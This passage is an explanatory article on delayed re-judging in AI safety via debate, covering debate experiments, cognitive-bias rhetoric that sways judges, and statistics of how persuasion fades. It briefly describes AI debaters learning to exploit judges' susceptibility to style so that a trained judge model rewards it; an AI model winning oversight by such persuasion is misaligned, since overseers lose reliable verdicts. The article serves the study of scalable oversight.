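# Delayed re-judging of AI debates: does a verdict survive once the persuasion has faded?

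## What is delayed re-judging, and why might an AI debate need it?

Delayed re-judging means asking the judge of a debate for a verdict, then asking the same judge the same question days, weeks or months later. In AI safety via debate (usually just "debate"), two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right or better supported. Researchers proposed the method as a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not check unaided. The judge usually decides within minutes of the last argument and may be swayed partly by a confident tone or a well-turned phrase. Asking again later can show how much of the verdict remains once such effects have worn off.

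### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under a simple instruction, such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack the weak points in the other's case.

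"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge, thinking of the weather, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, so the judge now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and the judge favours Bali again. The debate ends when one side no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. The hope is that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies gives the opponent a winning reply, and honesty is the best strategy.

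Irving and colleagues support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm $H$ replaces the human judge, reading a transcript and returning true or false. If a single AI offers one statement $x$ in support of its answer to a question $q$, the judge can settle questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, which asserts that some statement checks out. If an opponent can reply with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, so the statement must check out against every possible reply. Further rounds add more alternations of $\exists$ and $\forall$. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

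This analogy assumes that $H$ always returns the same output for the same transcript. This matters for delayed re-judging because people might not be so consistent. If someone prefers Bali on Monday and Alaska two weeks later, based on the same transcript, then for the purposes of the theorem they are two judges, and the debaters tried to persuade only the first.

A verdict that doesn't last affects more than the question it settles, because verdicts are also meant to serve as a training signal. The AI debates a copy of itself, and training strengthens whatever won. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict what human judges would decide and letting it judge most of the debates. More recently, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate as a way for a weaker judge to assign rewards to a stronger model's answers.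 If some mannerism sways judges for ten minutes, the predictor learns to reward it and the debaters learn to produce it, even if no judge would stand by the resulting verdicts a week later.

Testing whether an opposing debater helps the judge requires a comparison without one. The usual choice is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common technique of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges could not read, and the debaters and consultants in the main experiment were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges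 reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 argued in place of people.

They found that in a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had ended the session too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. A judge who stops right after switching has not heard any reply to the argument that changed their mind.

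### Questions with no answer key

Michael and colleagues could count mistakes because the stories settled the answers. Mistakes can't be counted this way on a value question, meaning a question of morals, policy or strategy with no agreed answer. Irving and Askell (2019) explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since otherwise one could train a model on that source directly. They add that without a source of truth, nobody can measure whether the debate reached the right answer. They recommend starting with questions that experimenters can check and working up from there.

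Bad persuasion tends to produce detectably wrong answers on a checkable question, but it can go unnoticed on a question such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre. One judge might vote yes because of a sound argument about air quality, and another because the debater on that side was fluent and the other one rambled. Both report the same verdict, perhaps with the same confidence, and no later discovery will show that either was wrong. Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a reader could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where people may refuse to move from a mistaken initial sentiment.

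Irving and Askell's account of human values suggests what a good verdict on such a question would be. They describe human values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". At the limit this becomes what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which Irving and Askell explain as the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them. Nobody can run that experiment, but delayed re-judging gives judges one part of it, a little more time. Irving and Askell propose something similar when they suggest identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people who had longer to think, though re-judging compares a judge with their own earlier self rather than with other people. Both methods are weak approximations of reflective equilibrium. A fortnight gives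 the judge no new knowledge and removes no bias, and many judges will spend it thinking about other things.

The few AI debates on contested questions show why even a rough approximation would be useful. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, but with an AI model as the judge. *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026) had six people watch AI-generated debates on 20 societal topics, in the form of Japanese rap battles. Of their 120 responses, 63 showed a changed stance after watching, mostly a modest shift, which the paper interprets as thoughtful reconsideration. That may be right, but if the participants had been swayed by the entertainment and changed back within days, the result would have been the same. Ordinary wavering between the two times they were asked might also have produced it.

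### What experiments measure now

The most careful work with human judges uses checkable claims, though some of them are heated. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease as true or false. The claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each judge first gave an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions along the way. At the end, the judge answered again and wrote a justification. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average, and the team analysed 448 with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

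| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after | Consultancy: accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptical ones somewhat better, so debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream group but was only 4.7 points, and not statistically significant, for the sceptics. The two groups began within a few points of each other. General beliefs about the pandemic evidently did little to predict how well someone could judge a specific claim, such as one about cloth masks, so this was a milder test of biased judges than the recruitment suggests.

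In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge started out right and met a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In about half of those short sessions, the judge gave up the right answer. In another 83, the judge started out wrong and met a consultant arguing for the truth, and three quarters of the time the judge switched to the right answer. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Rahman and colleagues recorded the final answers right after the last round, so we don't know how many judges in either group would have answered the same way a month later.

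In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how far presentation alone can move a verdict by changing the rhetoric while keeping the question and evidence fixed. They used detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both drew on the same set of facts. The team then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, and left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each rewrite used one of four methods: anchoring (the pull of whatever information comes first), professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or longer speeches. The team applied each method sometimes to the side with the truth and sometimes to the side without it, so the design separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

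Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. Rewriting one side's speeches moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it had the rewritten speeches and how often they chose it when its opponent had them, so the full difference was about 17 points. Separate estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and the data could not show whether the effects differed in size.

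Two features of the design limit how far the 8.6-point figure can be trusted as a measure of empty rhetoric. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it had shifted at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and shifted none the other way, so the figure probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, so some of their influence may have been legitimate, and there would be no reason to expect that part to fade.

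Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could partly reflect two of them being easier than the other two. Participants who correctly identified the side with the slanted speeches chose that side less often than those who didn't (48% against 63%). But they were asked about slant after giving their verdict, and people may be more likely to see slant in a case they have already rejected.

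### The missing follow-up

No AI debate experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have collected its judges' verdicts again after days or weeks. Rahman and colleagues asked for verdicts before the debate and straight after it, and Liu and colleagues asked only once. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked before and after the debate, and in some conditions again after a group discussion, all in the same sitting. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer as soon as each debate ended, to help them improve, so judges asked again later would only be repeating that answer.

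Practical obstacles don't explain the gap, since researchers who study one-sided persuasion by AI do recontact people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did so after a month, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) after about two weeks. Recontacting people is an ordinary technique, though some drop out. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), where people argued about politics with an AI and returned for another session, 34% dropped out in between. Debate researchers seem to have had little use for the technique as long as they could check verdicts against an answer key, because they have mostly wanted to know whether judges get the right answer.

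In the founding paper, Irving and colleagues worried that each new statement might swing the judge back to the other side, right up to the end. They proposed a similar check, asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate to see whether it settles. Delayed re-judging asks again after the final statement, when the judge has to think of any further arguments alone.

The method in AI training most similar to delayed re-judging is probably *RLHS* (Liang, Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It shows evaluators a plausible simulation of how an AI's answer would turn out before collecting their feedback, because an AI can inflate people's expectations more easily than it can inflate results. The simulation gives evaluators new information, whereas delayed re-judging changes only when the judge answers, so any benefit must come from the passage of time alone.

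### The prediction

Delayed re-judging is based on the prediction that influence from reasons will outlast influence from a momentary impression. If so, two weeks after the detective debates, the people who read slanted speeches should have moved back towards the verdicts of those who read the plain versions. The judges who explained their choice by physical evidence should mostly have kept their verdicts. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges whom a truthful consultant had corrected should keep their new answer more often than judges whom a false one had misled. If the prediction holds on questions like these, where it can be checked against an answer key, a fading verdict on a value question would be a warning that the debate had been won on style.

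Either half of it may be wrong. The following sections test both halves, mostly against evidence from related research on ordinary persuasion and on conversations with a single AI.

The impression a debate leaves can easily last after the debate ends. A judge who has forgotten the whole debate may still remember voting for Bali, and vote for it again only for that reason. More time with a question also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI system's answers to hard questions in fields such as law and surgery and had them research those answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

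Good reasons can be hard to remember. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference that a layperson can check. Suppose the judge checks it correctly and votes for the right side. Three weeks later, the judge may not remember why the inference mattered and may go back to their first guess, even though the argument that changed their mind was sound.

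## How is the fading of a verdict measured?

The usual measure is retention: the effect of the persuasion at a later asking, divided by its effect right afterwards. Both effects are differences from a comparison group. If $T$ is the average answer among people exposed to the persuasion and $C$ is the average answer in the comparison group, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{T_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{later}}}{T_{\text{at once}} - C_{\text{at once}}}$$

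A retention of 100% means the groups are as far apart as on the first day, and 0% means they no longer differ.

In an invented example modelled on the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, two groups of judges read a debate about banning cars from a city centre. A writer has boosted side A's rhetoric for one group and side B's for the other. Side A wins 60% of the verdicts when it has the boost and 44% when side B has it. The 16-point difference includes the boost twice, once for A and once against it, so the effect of the boost is 8 points. A month later the same judges vote again, and side A wins 55% and 49%. The effect is now 3 points, so retention is 3/8, or 37.5%.

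The measure suits value questions because it can be calculated without knowing whether the ban is a good idea. It also corrects for outside events that shift both groups equally. If news about air pollution had pushed both groups 5 points towards side A during the month, the later figures would be 60% and 54%, and the boost would still be 3 points. But a researcher who had followed only the first group would have seen 60% both times and concluded that nothing had faded.

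Retention is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it's often very uncertain. If a follow-up to Liu and colleagues' experiment had found exactly 3 points remaining, retention would be about a third, based on their central estimate of 8.6 points for the immediate effect. Their range of plausible values would put it anywhere from a fifth to 100%. When the immediate effect is close to zero, the ratio means very little, and it's better to report the later effect in points.

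### Half-lives and what they leave out

Retention at one month doesn't reveal what will happen by the third month. For that, one needs some assumption about the shape of the decline. A simple one is

$$E(t) = E_0\left[f + (1-f)\,2^{-t/h}\right]$$

where $E_0$ is the immediate effect, $f$ is the share of it that never fades, and $h$ is the half-life of the rest. It's tempting to read $f$ as the part of the effect that came from good reasons and the rest as the part that came from style. Nothing in the equation supports that reading. Judges who merely repeat a remembered vote add to $f$ too.

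With one measurement straight after the debate and one a month later, there are many combinations of $f$ and $h$ that fit equally well. These three all match the invented example:

| Lasting share $f$ | Half-life $h$ | Retention at 30 days | Retention at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 days | 37.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 12 days | 37.5% | 25% |
| 37.5% | 2 days | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The influence of the rhetoric is fading toward zero in the top row, but in the bottom row it stopped fading weeks ago and left the judges with a permanent bias.

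In principle, a second follow-up at twice the interval would tell these apart. Let $x = 2^{-t/h}$ be the fraction of the fading part left at the first follow-up. The loss by then is $(1-f)(1-x)$, and the further loss by the second follow-up is $(1-f)\,x\,(1-x)$. Dividing the second loss by the first gives $x$, which determines the half-life and then $f$. In the example, the first loss is 62.5% of the original effect. If another 10.4% is lost by day 60, $x$ is one sixth, which corresponds to the middle row of the table.

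Three measurements are only just enough to fit the curve, though, so checking whether it has the right shape takes a fourth. The curve also can't represent an effect that grows with time, because it only falls.

### Judges who flip without changing their minds

A simple count of the judges who give a different verdict the second time would include test-retest noise, meaning changes of answer that don't come from a real change of view. People misread the question, click the wrong button, or feel torn and pick whichever side comes to mind.

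Suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of misreporting the judge's real view, independently of the other answer. Even if no judge changes sides, about 18% will appear to have done so, because the probability that exactly one of a judge's two answers misreports their view is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. If a share $c$ of the judges really do change sides, the expected flip rate is $0.18 + 0.64c$. An observed rate of 25% would then mean that about 11% had changed sides, but the researcher would somehow need to know the 10% figure to work this out.

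Real moral judgments are about this unstable. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone must decide whether to cause one death to prevent several. When 288 people, nearly all British, rated six such dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least a little, and 14% crossed the middle of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. No one had tried to persuade them between the two sessions. A slip rate of just under 8% would produce that 14%.

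Dilemmas of this kind are meant to be hard, but that doesn't seem to be why people's opinions about them change. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared them with the items on two general questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three metrics. He also could not easily explain the changes by people having found reasons to change their minds.

Asking a third time helps separate noise from real change, because someone who has been convinced should mostly stay convinced. Much of the change in the dilemma experiment looks like wavering. People who changed their answers between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change them again in the third, and only about a sixth of the changed ratings came from participants who said, when asked, that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds.

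Flip rates and averages can also give completely different results. Suppose 100 judges split 52 to 48 in favour of side A. If ten of A's judges switch to B and ten of B's switch to A, a fifth of the judges have flipped but the split is still 52 to 48. Or everyone who voted for A might drop from 90% confidence in it to 60%. Average confidence in A would fall by almost 16 points without any verdict changing. Retention follows the averages, so we can use it to measure whether rhetoric still tilts the outcome, but not whether any particular judge has kept their view.

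Noise can also distort retention if its rate changes between the two askings. If a tenth of answers are slips, a true difference of 20 points between two groups will show up as 16. A constant slip rate cancels out of the ratio, but judges who have half forgotten the debate may answer more carelessly. If the slip rate has risen to 20% by the follow-up, the same difference will show up as 12 points, and retention will come out at 75% even though every judge holds the same view as before. Letting judges reread the transcript might reduce the carelessness, but it would also expose them to the rhetoric again.

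### What the comparison group does in the meantime

An effect can shrink because the persuaded people drift back or because the comparison group drifts towards them. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) shows how much this distinction can matter. Its 375 participants each firmly believed at least one psychology myth, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. They rated 16 such statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the experiment targeted the one each person rated highest.

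A third of the participants had a three-round conversation with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against the misconception and responded to their own reasons for believing it. Another third read a textbook-style passage on the subject. The rest chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated the statements again straight afterwards, and most did so again after ten days and after two months. These are the average ratings of the targeted misconception among people who answered all four times:

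| Group | Before | At once | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective AI conversation | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data with a model that also includes people who missed a follow-up. The estimated gap between the corrective conversation and the unrelated chat was 36.6 points immediately afterwards, 29.6 after ten days and 20.8 after two months. Retention at two months was therefore 57%, which could be read as people going back on nearly half of what they had conceded.

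They hadn't. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues split the change in the gap into its two parts:

$$\text{change in gap} = (T_{\text{later}} - T_{\text{at once}}) - (C_{\text{later}} - C_{\text{at once}})$$

Over the two months, belief rose by 6.0 points in the corrected group and fell by 9.8 points in the unrelated-chat group, although nobody had given the second group any reason to doubt it. The measured effect of the correction therefore shrank by 15.8 points, and 62% of that came from the change in the unrelated-chat group.

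Part of that fall may be regression to the mean. The statement a person rates highest out of 16 will tend to be one they rated a bit too highly that day, so their next rating will tend to be lower. A debate experiment could easily introduce the same problem, for instance by following up only the most confident judges.

This doesn't make the 57% wrong. If the corrected people's ratings would have drifted down anyway, the conversation does make less difference after two months than it did at first. But whether people return to their old beliefs is a separate question, and someone who wants to know if verdicts survive will probably care about both.

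Measured retention also depends on the comparison group. Compared with the textbook passage, the corrective conversation had an advantage of 9.8 points immediately, 12.9 after ten days and 8.2 after two months. That is 84% retention, since both groups had rebounded by similar amounts. Corbett and Tangen concluded that the two methods had converged by two months, because the difference was no longer statistically significant. The reanalysis suggests that the gap may hardly have narrowed. The two-month test had fewer people and a stricter threshold to allow for multiple comparisons, so the same gap was harder to detect. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the narrowing runs from −5.1 to 8.2 points, so the data can't rule out that most of the advantage had disappeared.

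A debate experiment would face the same choice of comparison. Comparing judges with people who saw only the question would measure how much of the debate's whole influence lasts. Comparing debate with consultancy would measure how long the benefit of having an opponent lasts. The mirror-image design in the invented example isolates the effect of the rhetoric. Both groups in that design also read about the same topic at the same length, so any drift is more likely to affect both.

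The tutoring data also show that three measurements constrain a decay curve only loosely. With two months counted as 60 days, the gaps with the unrelated-chat group fit a half-life of about 13 days and a lasting share of 55%. But they are also compatible with a half-life of 73 days and no lasting share. That second curve puts the ten-day gap at 33 points, inside the 95% confidence interval of 22.4 to 36.9. After a year, the first curve predicts a gap of 20 points and the second a gap of about one point.

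### People who don't come back

Some judges will ignore the second invitation. If they drop out at random, the experiment only loses precision. Differential attrition, where one group loses more judges than another or loses a different kind of judge, can create the appearance of fading or hide real fading.

If each group in the invented debate has 100 judges and none of them ever changes their mind, true retention is 100%. In the group where side A had the boost, 60 judges voted for A. Suppose 15 of them feel a little foolish about their vote and don't return, which leaves 45 votes for A out of 85, or 53%. Everyone in the other group returns, and A still has 44% there. The difference between the groups has fallen from 16 points to 9, so measured retention is only 56%.

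In the tutoring experiment, 20% of the unrelated-chat group had dropped out by two months, compared with 11% of the corrective group and 8% of the textbook group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested how the results would change if the dropouts differed from those who stayed. If dropouts from the unrelated-chat group believed their misconception 30 points more strongly than assumed, that group's share of the loss would fall from 62% to 39%. The share stayed above half when they kept the assumed ratings within the 0–100 scale. The gap itself narrowed in every scenario they tested.

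Participants dropped out at two stages of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). About a week after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people who suspected a conspiracy talked to an AI that argued against their theory, read a list of facts, or chatted with the AI about cats and dogs. Before the end of the first session, 28 people had quit the debunking conversation, 12 the chat about pets and 3 the list of facts. If those 28 quit because the AI irritated them, results based only on the people who stayed would overstate how persuasive it was.

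The team mainly dealt with dropout by keeping the people who left in the analysis and assuming that their beliefs hadn't changed. They also calculated Lee bounds, which discard the most extreme answers from whichever group lost fewer people until both groups have the same dropout rate. Calculating the effect once without the highest answers and once without the lowest gives its range under the worst assumptions about who left. The immediate effects in this experiment remained under both methods.

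The result a month later was less robust. About 86% of the debunking group and 82% of the others returned, a difference small enough to be chance. Among those who returned, the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, which was just statistically significant. When Costello and colleagues gave more weight to returners who resembled the people who had dropped out, the estimate fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant. A debate experiment would be looking for later effects of a similar size, so it would need to plan for dropout from the start.

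### The persistence coefficient

Several studies of AI persuasion report a different number, which is easy to mistake for retention. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk to an AI that argued for one of the two candidates in the 2024 presidential election, and contacted them again more than a month later. If $t_0$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are a person's ratings before the conversation, right after it and at the follow-up, they fitted the equation

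$$t_2 - t_0 = b_0 + b_1(t_1 - t_0) + b_2 t_0$$

The persistence coefficient, $b_1$, estimates how much of a person's immediate change is still there later. It is 1 if everyone keeps their whole change and 0 if the later answers are unrelated to the immediate change.

The persistence coefficient has more statistical power than an ordinary comparison of the groups at follow-up. A group average includes everyone the conversation never moved, and these people add noise but no information about fading. Lin and colleagues ran simulations with 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and rate of decay. The coefficient was statistically significant in 85% of them, while the group comparison was significant in only 41%. On average, the coefficient also matched the persistence they had programmed in.

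Those simulated people, however, reported their views without error in the first two rounds. Real judges make errors, and these errors alone can look like persistence. If the judges with a 10% slip rate are asked three times and their views never change, 18 in every 100 will still appear to switch between the first answer and the second. Nine of those 18 slipped the first time, and most of them will repeat their second answer when asked again. The other nine slipped the second time, and most of them will return to their first answer. On average, nine of the 18 will repeat their second answer at the third asking, so a researcher would wrongly report that half of the change had lasted.

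Ratings on a scale have the same problem. If three ratings differ only by independent noise and any two of them correlate at $r$, the persistence coefficient is $r/(1+r)$. With the correlation of 0.66 found for moral dilemmas, the coefficient is 0.40. In a real study, ratings differ because of both noise and real changes of view, and the coefficient does not separate the two.

The coefficient isn't a treatment effect, as Costello and colleagues state when they use it. The experiment randomly assigns people to conversations, but not how far each person moves, and whatever made them movable may also affect what they say a month later. The coefficient also counts change from any source. In the Kirk experiment, it didn't differ significantly between the people who had received the debunking and the comparison groups, who had read facts or talked about pets. Correcting for dropouts barely changed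 the coefficient for belief in other conspiracy theories, which went from 19% to 21%, but the actual difference between the groups was no longer significant after the correction.

The election study shows how much the two measures can differ. For the probability of voting for Trump, the persistence coefficient was 0.63, but the difference between the groups fell from 2.2 percentage points to 0.04, a retention of about 2%. For the probability of voting for Harris, the coefficient was 0.50, but the difference only fell from 3.1 points to 3.0. The follow-up differences are imprecise, so neither retention figure is very reliable on its own. For candidate preference, the main outcome, the two measures were closer. The coefficient was 0.34, and 26% of the difference between the groups remained, though that remainder wasn't statistically significant. When Lin and colleagues recalculated the coefficient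 assuming that the 16% who didn't return had lost all of their change, it fell to 0.25.

The coefficient could still help compare kinds of persuasion, such as that of the truthful and false consultants in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. If noise inflated both figures about equally, the difference between them would still be informative. But the comparison would need care, because the judges who give in to a false argument may be different people from those who accept a true one.

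## How fast does ordinary persuasion fade, and what makes it last?

Most persuasion loses much of its effect within days, though some of it lasts for months. Political advertising is among the fastest to fade. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) found that half of an advertisement's influence on voters in the 2000 US presidential election was gone after about four days. Newspaper opinion pieces have kept half of their effect for a month, and a ten-minute doorstep conversation still had an effect after three months. This research is the best evidence on whether reasons outlast impressions, although none of it involved AI and most of it tested one-sided messages.

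### How much is left after days and weeks

Hill and colleagues combined television advertising records with survey interviews of about 12,000 people, a different group each day, over the last two months of the 2000 campaign. Per viewing, ads shown on the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect on people's preferences as ads from the previous six weeks, though about 5 to 10% of an ad's influence lasted the full six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half of the influence faded within a day or two, and there was little sign of any after five days.

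These half-lives depend heavily on the curve fitted to the data. The same presidential data give a half-life of 11 days with an exponential curve and 2 days with a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens. Hill and colleagues preferred curves that flatten, because comparing blocks of days without assuming any curve also showed a quick loss followed by a slow one. The study was not a randomised experiment, since the campaigns decided where and when to advertise.

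*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reported 18 experiments, mostly repeats of other researchers' work. People answered questions right after seeing a message and again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained, but this varied widely. Research reports on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their effect. Presenting gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a clear effect at first and none ten days later.

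Coppock had expected differences of this sort. In his model, an opinion is a weighted sum of considerations:

$$Y = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Each $c_j$ is something the person has in mind about the issue, and $w_j$ is how much it counts at that moment. Framing raises the weight of a consideration the person already had, while new information adds a consideration. If weights drift back to normal while considerations stay, the effect of information should last longer than the effect of framing. Coppock classed experiments by how strongly their effects were likely to persist. The strong class kept 58% of its effect, the moderate class 34%, and the weak class 18%.

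This result comes closer than any other in research on ordinary persuasion to the prediction behind delayed re-judging, but it's less solid than it looks. Coppock registered ten of the 18 predictions in advance, but none of the five "strong" ones. The low figure for the weak class comes mostly from one very precise experiment, which told people what economists agree on. Leaving that experiment out raises the figure to about 37%, no lower than that of the moderate class. A consensus among economists is also arguably information, and if so, the rapid fading of its effect counts against the theory. The gap between the strong class and the other two is harder to explain away, though it still depends on how one researcher sorted the messages.

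Across the 60 comparisons in the 18 experiments, the size of the first effect was essentially unrelated to how well it lasted. If debates work the same way, a lopsided vote straight after a debate is no sign that the verdict will hold.

One of the 18 experiments ran longer than the others. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) describe it in full in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They gave 3,567 people either one of five published opinion pieces or nothing. Each piece took two to four minutes to read and argued for a libertarian position, such as a flat tax or funding the Amtrak railway through user fees. The pieces kept 52% of their initial effect after ten days and 50% after thirty. Under the decay formula given earlier, this suggests that about half the effect lasts and the rest fades with a half-life of roughly two days.

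Coppock and colleagues suggest that the op-eds had a temporary effect, because they brought certain considerations to the front of readers' minds, and a lasting one, because they taught readers something. The curve fits that explanation, but it would look the same if half of the effect had survived only because people remembered their earlier answers.

When the first effect is small, the picture gets much noisier. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, showed Americans articles or a video clip for or against breaking up big technology companies, from MSNBC or Fox News. A comparison group saw material about food. Everyone then picked, from a list of nine companies, those they would break up. The table gives the difference from the comparison group in the average number picked:

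| Material | At once | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in favour (MSNBC) | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Articles against (Fox News) | −0.21 | about 0 |
| Video in favour (MSNBC) | +0.49 | +0.23 |
| Video against (Fox News) | −0.31 | −0.11 |

Taken at face value, the retention estimates range from 0% to 141%. More than half of the people in the article experiment, and nearly half in the video experiment, didn't return for the second round. The results suggest that a single clip can still have an effect after a week, but they provide little evidence about which kinds of message last.

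Baum and colleagues also tried to test, on the issue of marijuana legalisation, whether a second article adds to the effect of the first. By their estimate, two Fox News articles could have had anywhere from about minus five to nearly six times the effect of one. They calculated that even a simplified experiment would need over 12,000 people to answer the question. Hill and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that small remaining effects can add up. If one presidential candidate steadily ran two ads for every one of the opponent's, the effects remaining on election day from the first five weeks would together be about as large as those from the final week.

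### Why effects fade

Persuasion may fade because people forget what they read. In that case the effect should shrink as their memory of the content fades, and a reminder should bring some of it back. Part of the measured effect may also never have been persuasion, because people first gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Most of the loss should then come as soon as that pressure lifts, with little afterward.

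Influences outside the experiment may also make persuasion fade. If people run into opposing messages, persuasion should fade faster on topics in the news than on obscure ones. If they slide back towards their party's position, persuasion that goes against the party line should fade faster than persuasion that agrees with it.

A wish to please the researcher would explain the early drop in the op-eds' effect, but it doesn't easily explain why half of the effect remained. To test for it, the researchers had half of the participants read another op-ed before the ten-day questions, so that it would be less obvious which answers were wanted. This made a negligible difference. Hill and colleagues also found rapid fading in real votes. In county election returns from 2000, one viewing of an ad on the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as one viewing in the previous six weeks.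 Voters casting a ballot have no researcher to please, so a view that will be gone in a week can still be sincere, and people will act on it.

The op-eds also test the party explanation. At first they moved Republicans by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.58. The effects then faded in a similar pattern in both groups, which is hard to explain if Democrats were being pulled back to a party line that Republicans had less reason to return to.

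*Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (Nyhan, Porter and Wood, 2022) reports an experiment that directly tested the effect of opposing messages. It randomly varied what people read about climate change over four rounds, with 2,898 people remaining in the last. News coverage of the science made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans and people who reject human-caused warming. Both gains shrank with time. Opinion pieces sceptical of the science also reduced them, but coverage of the political fight over climate did not.

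Time and opposing arguments therefore both weakened the effect, but a reminder of the partisan conflict alone apparently did not. According to GW Today's *Study*, a university news report on the experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to express disbelief in the scientific consensus after reading sceptical opinion pieces. Participants could also have come across climate sceptics on their own between rounds, so some of the apparent decay over time may be due to opposing arguments that the researchers didn't observe.

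Forgetting and opposing messages seem to be the best-supported explanations for why persuasion fades, and neither requires the original message to have been weak. The science coverage was accurate, and its effect still faded. A fading verdict therefore isn't a reliable sign of empty rhetoric. On a value question, the fading alone can't show whether the judge forgot a good argument or stopped being swayed by a bad one.

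### Thinking it through

The best-known theory of why some changes of mind last is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means effortful thinking about the arguments in a message. Someone who cares about the subject compares an argument with what they already know, thinks of objections, and perhaps answers them. If the argument holds up, they change their mind, and the new view is connected to many other things in memory, any of which can bring it back later.

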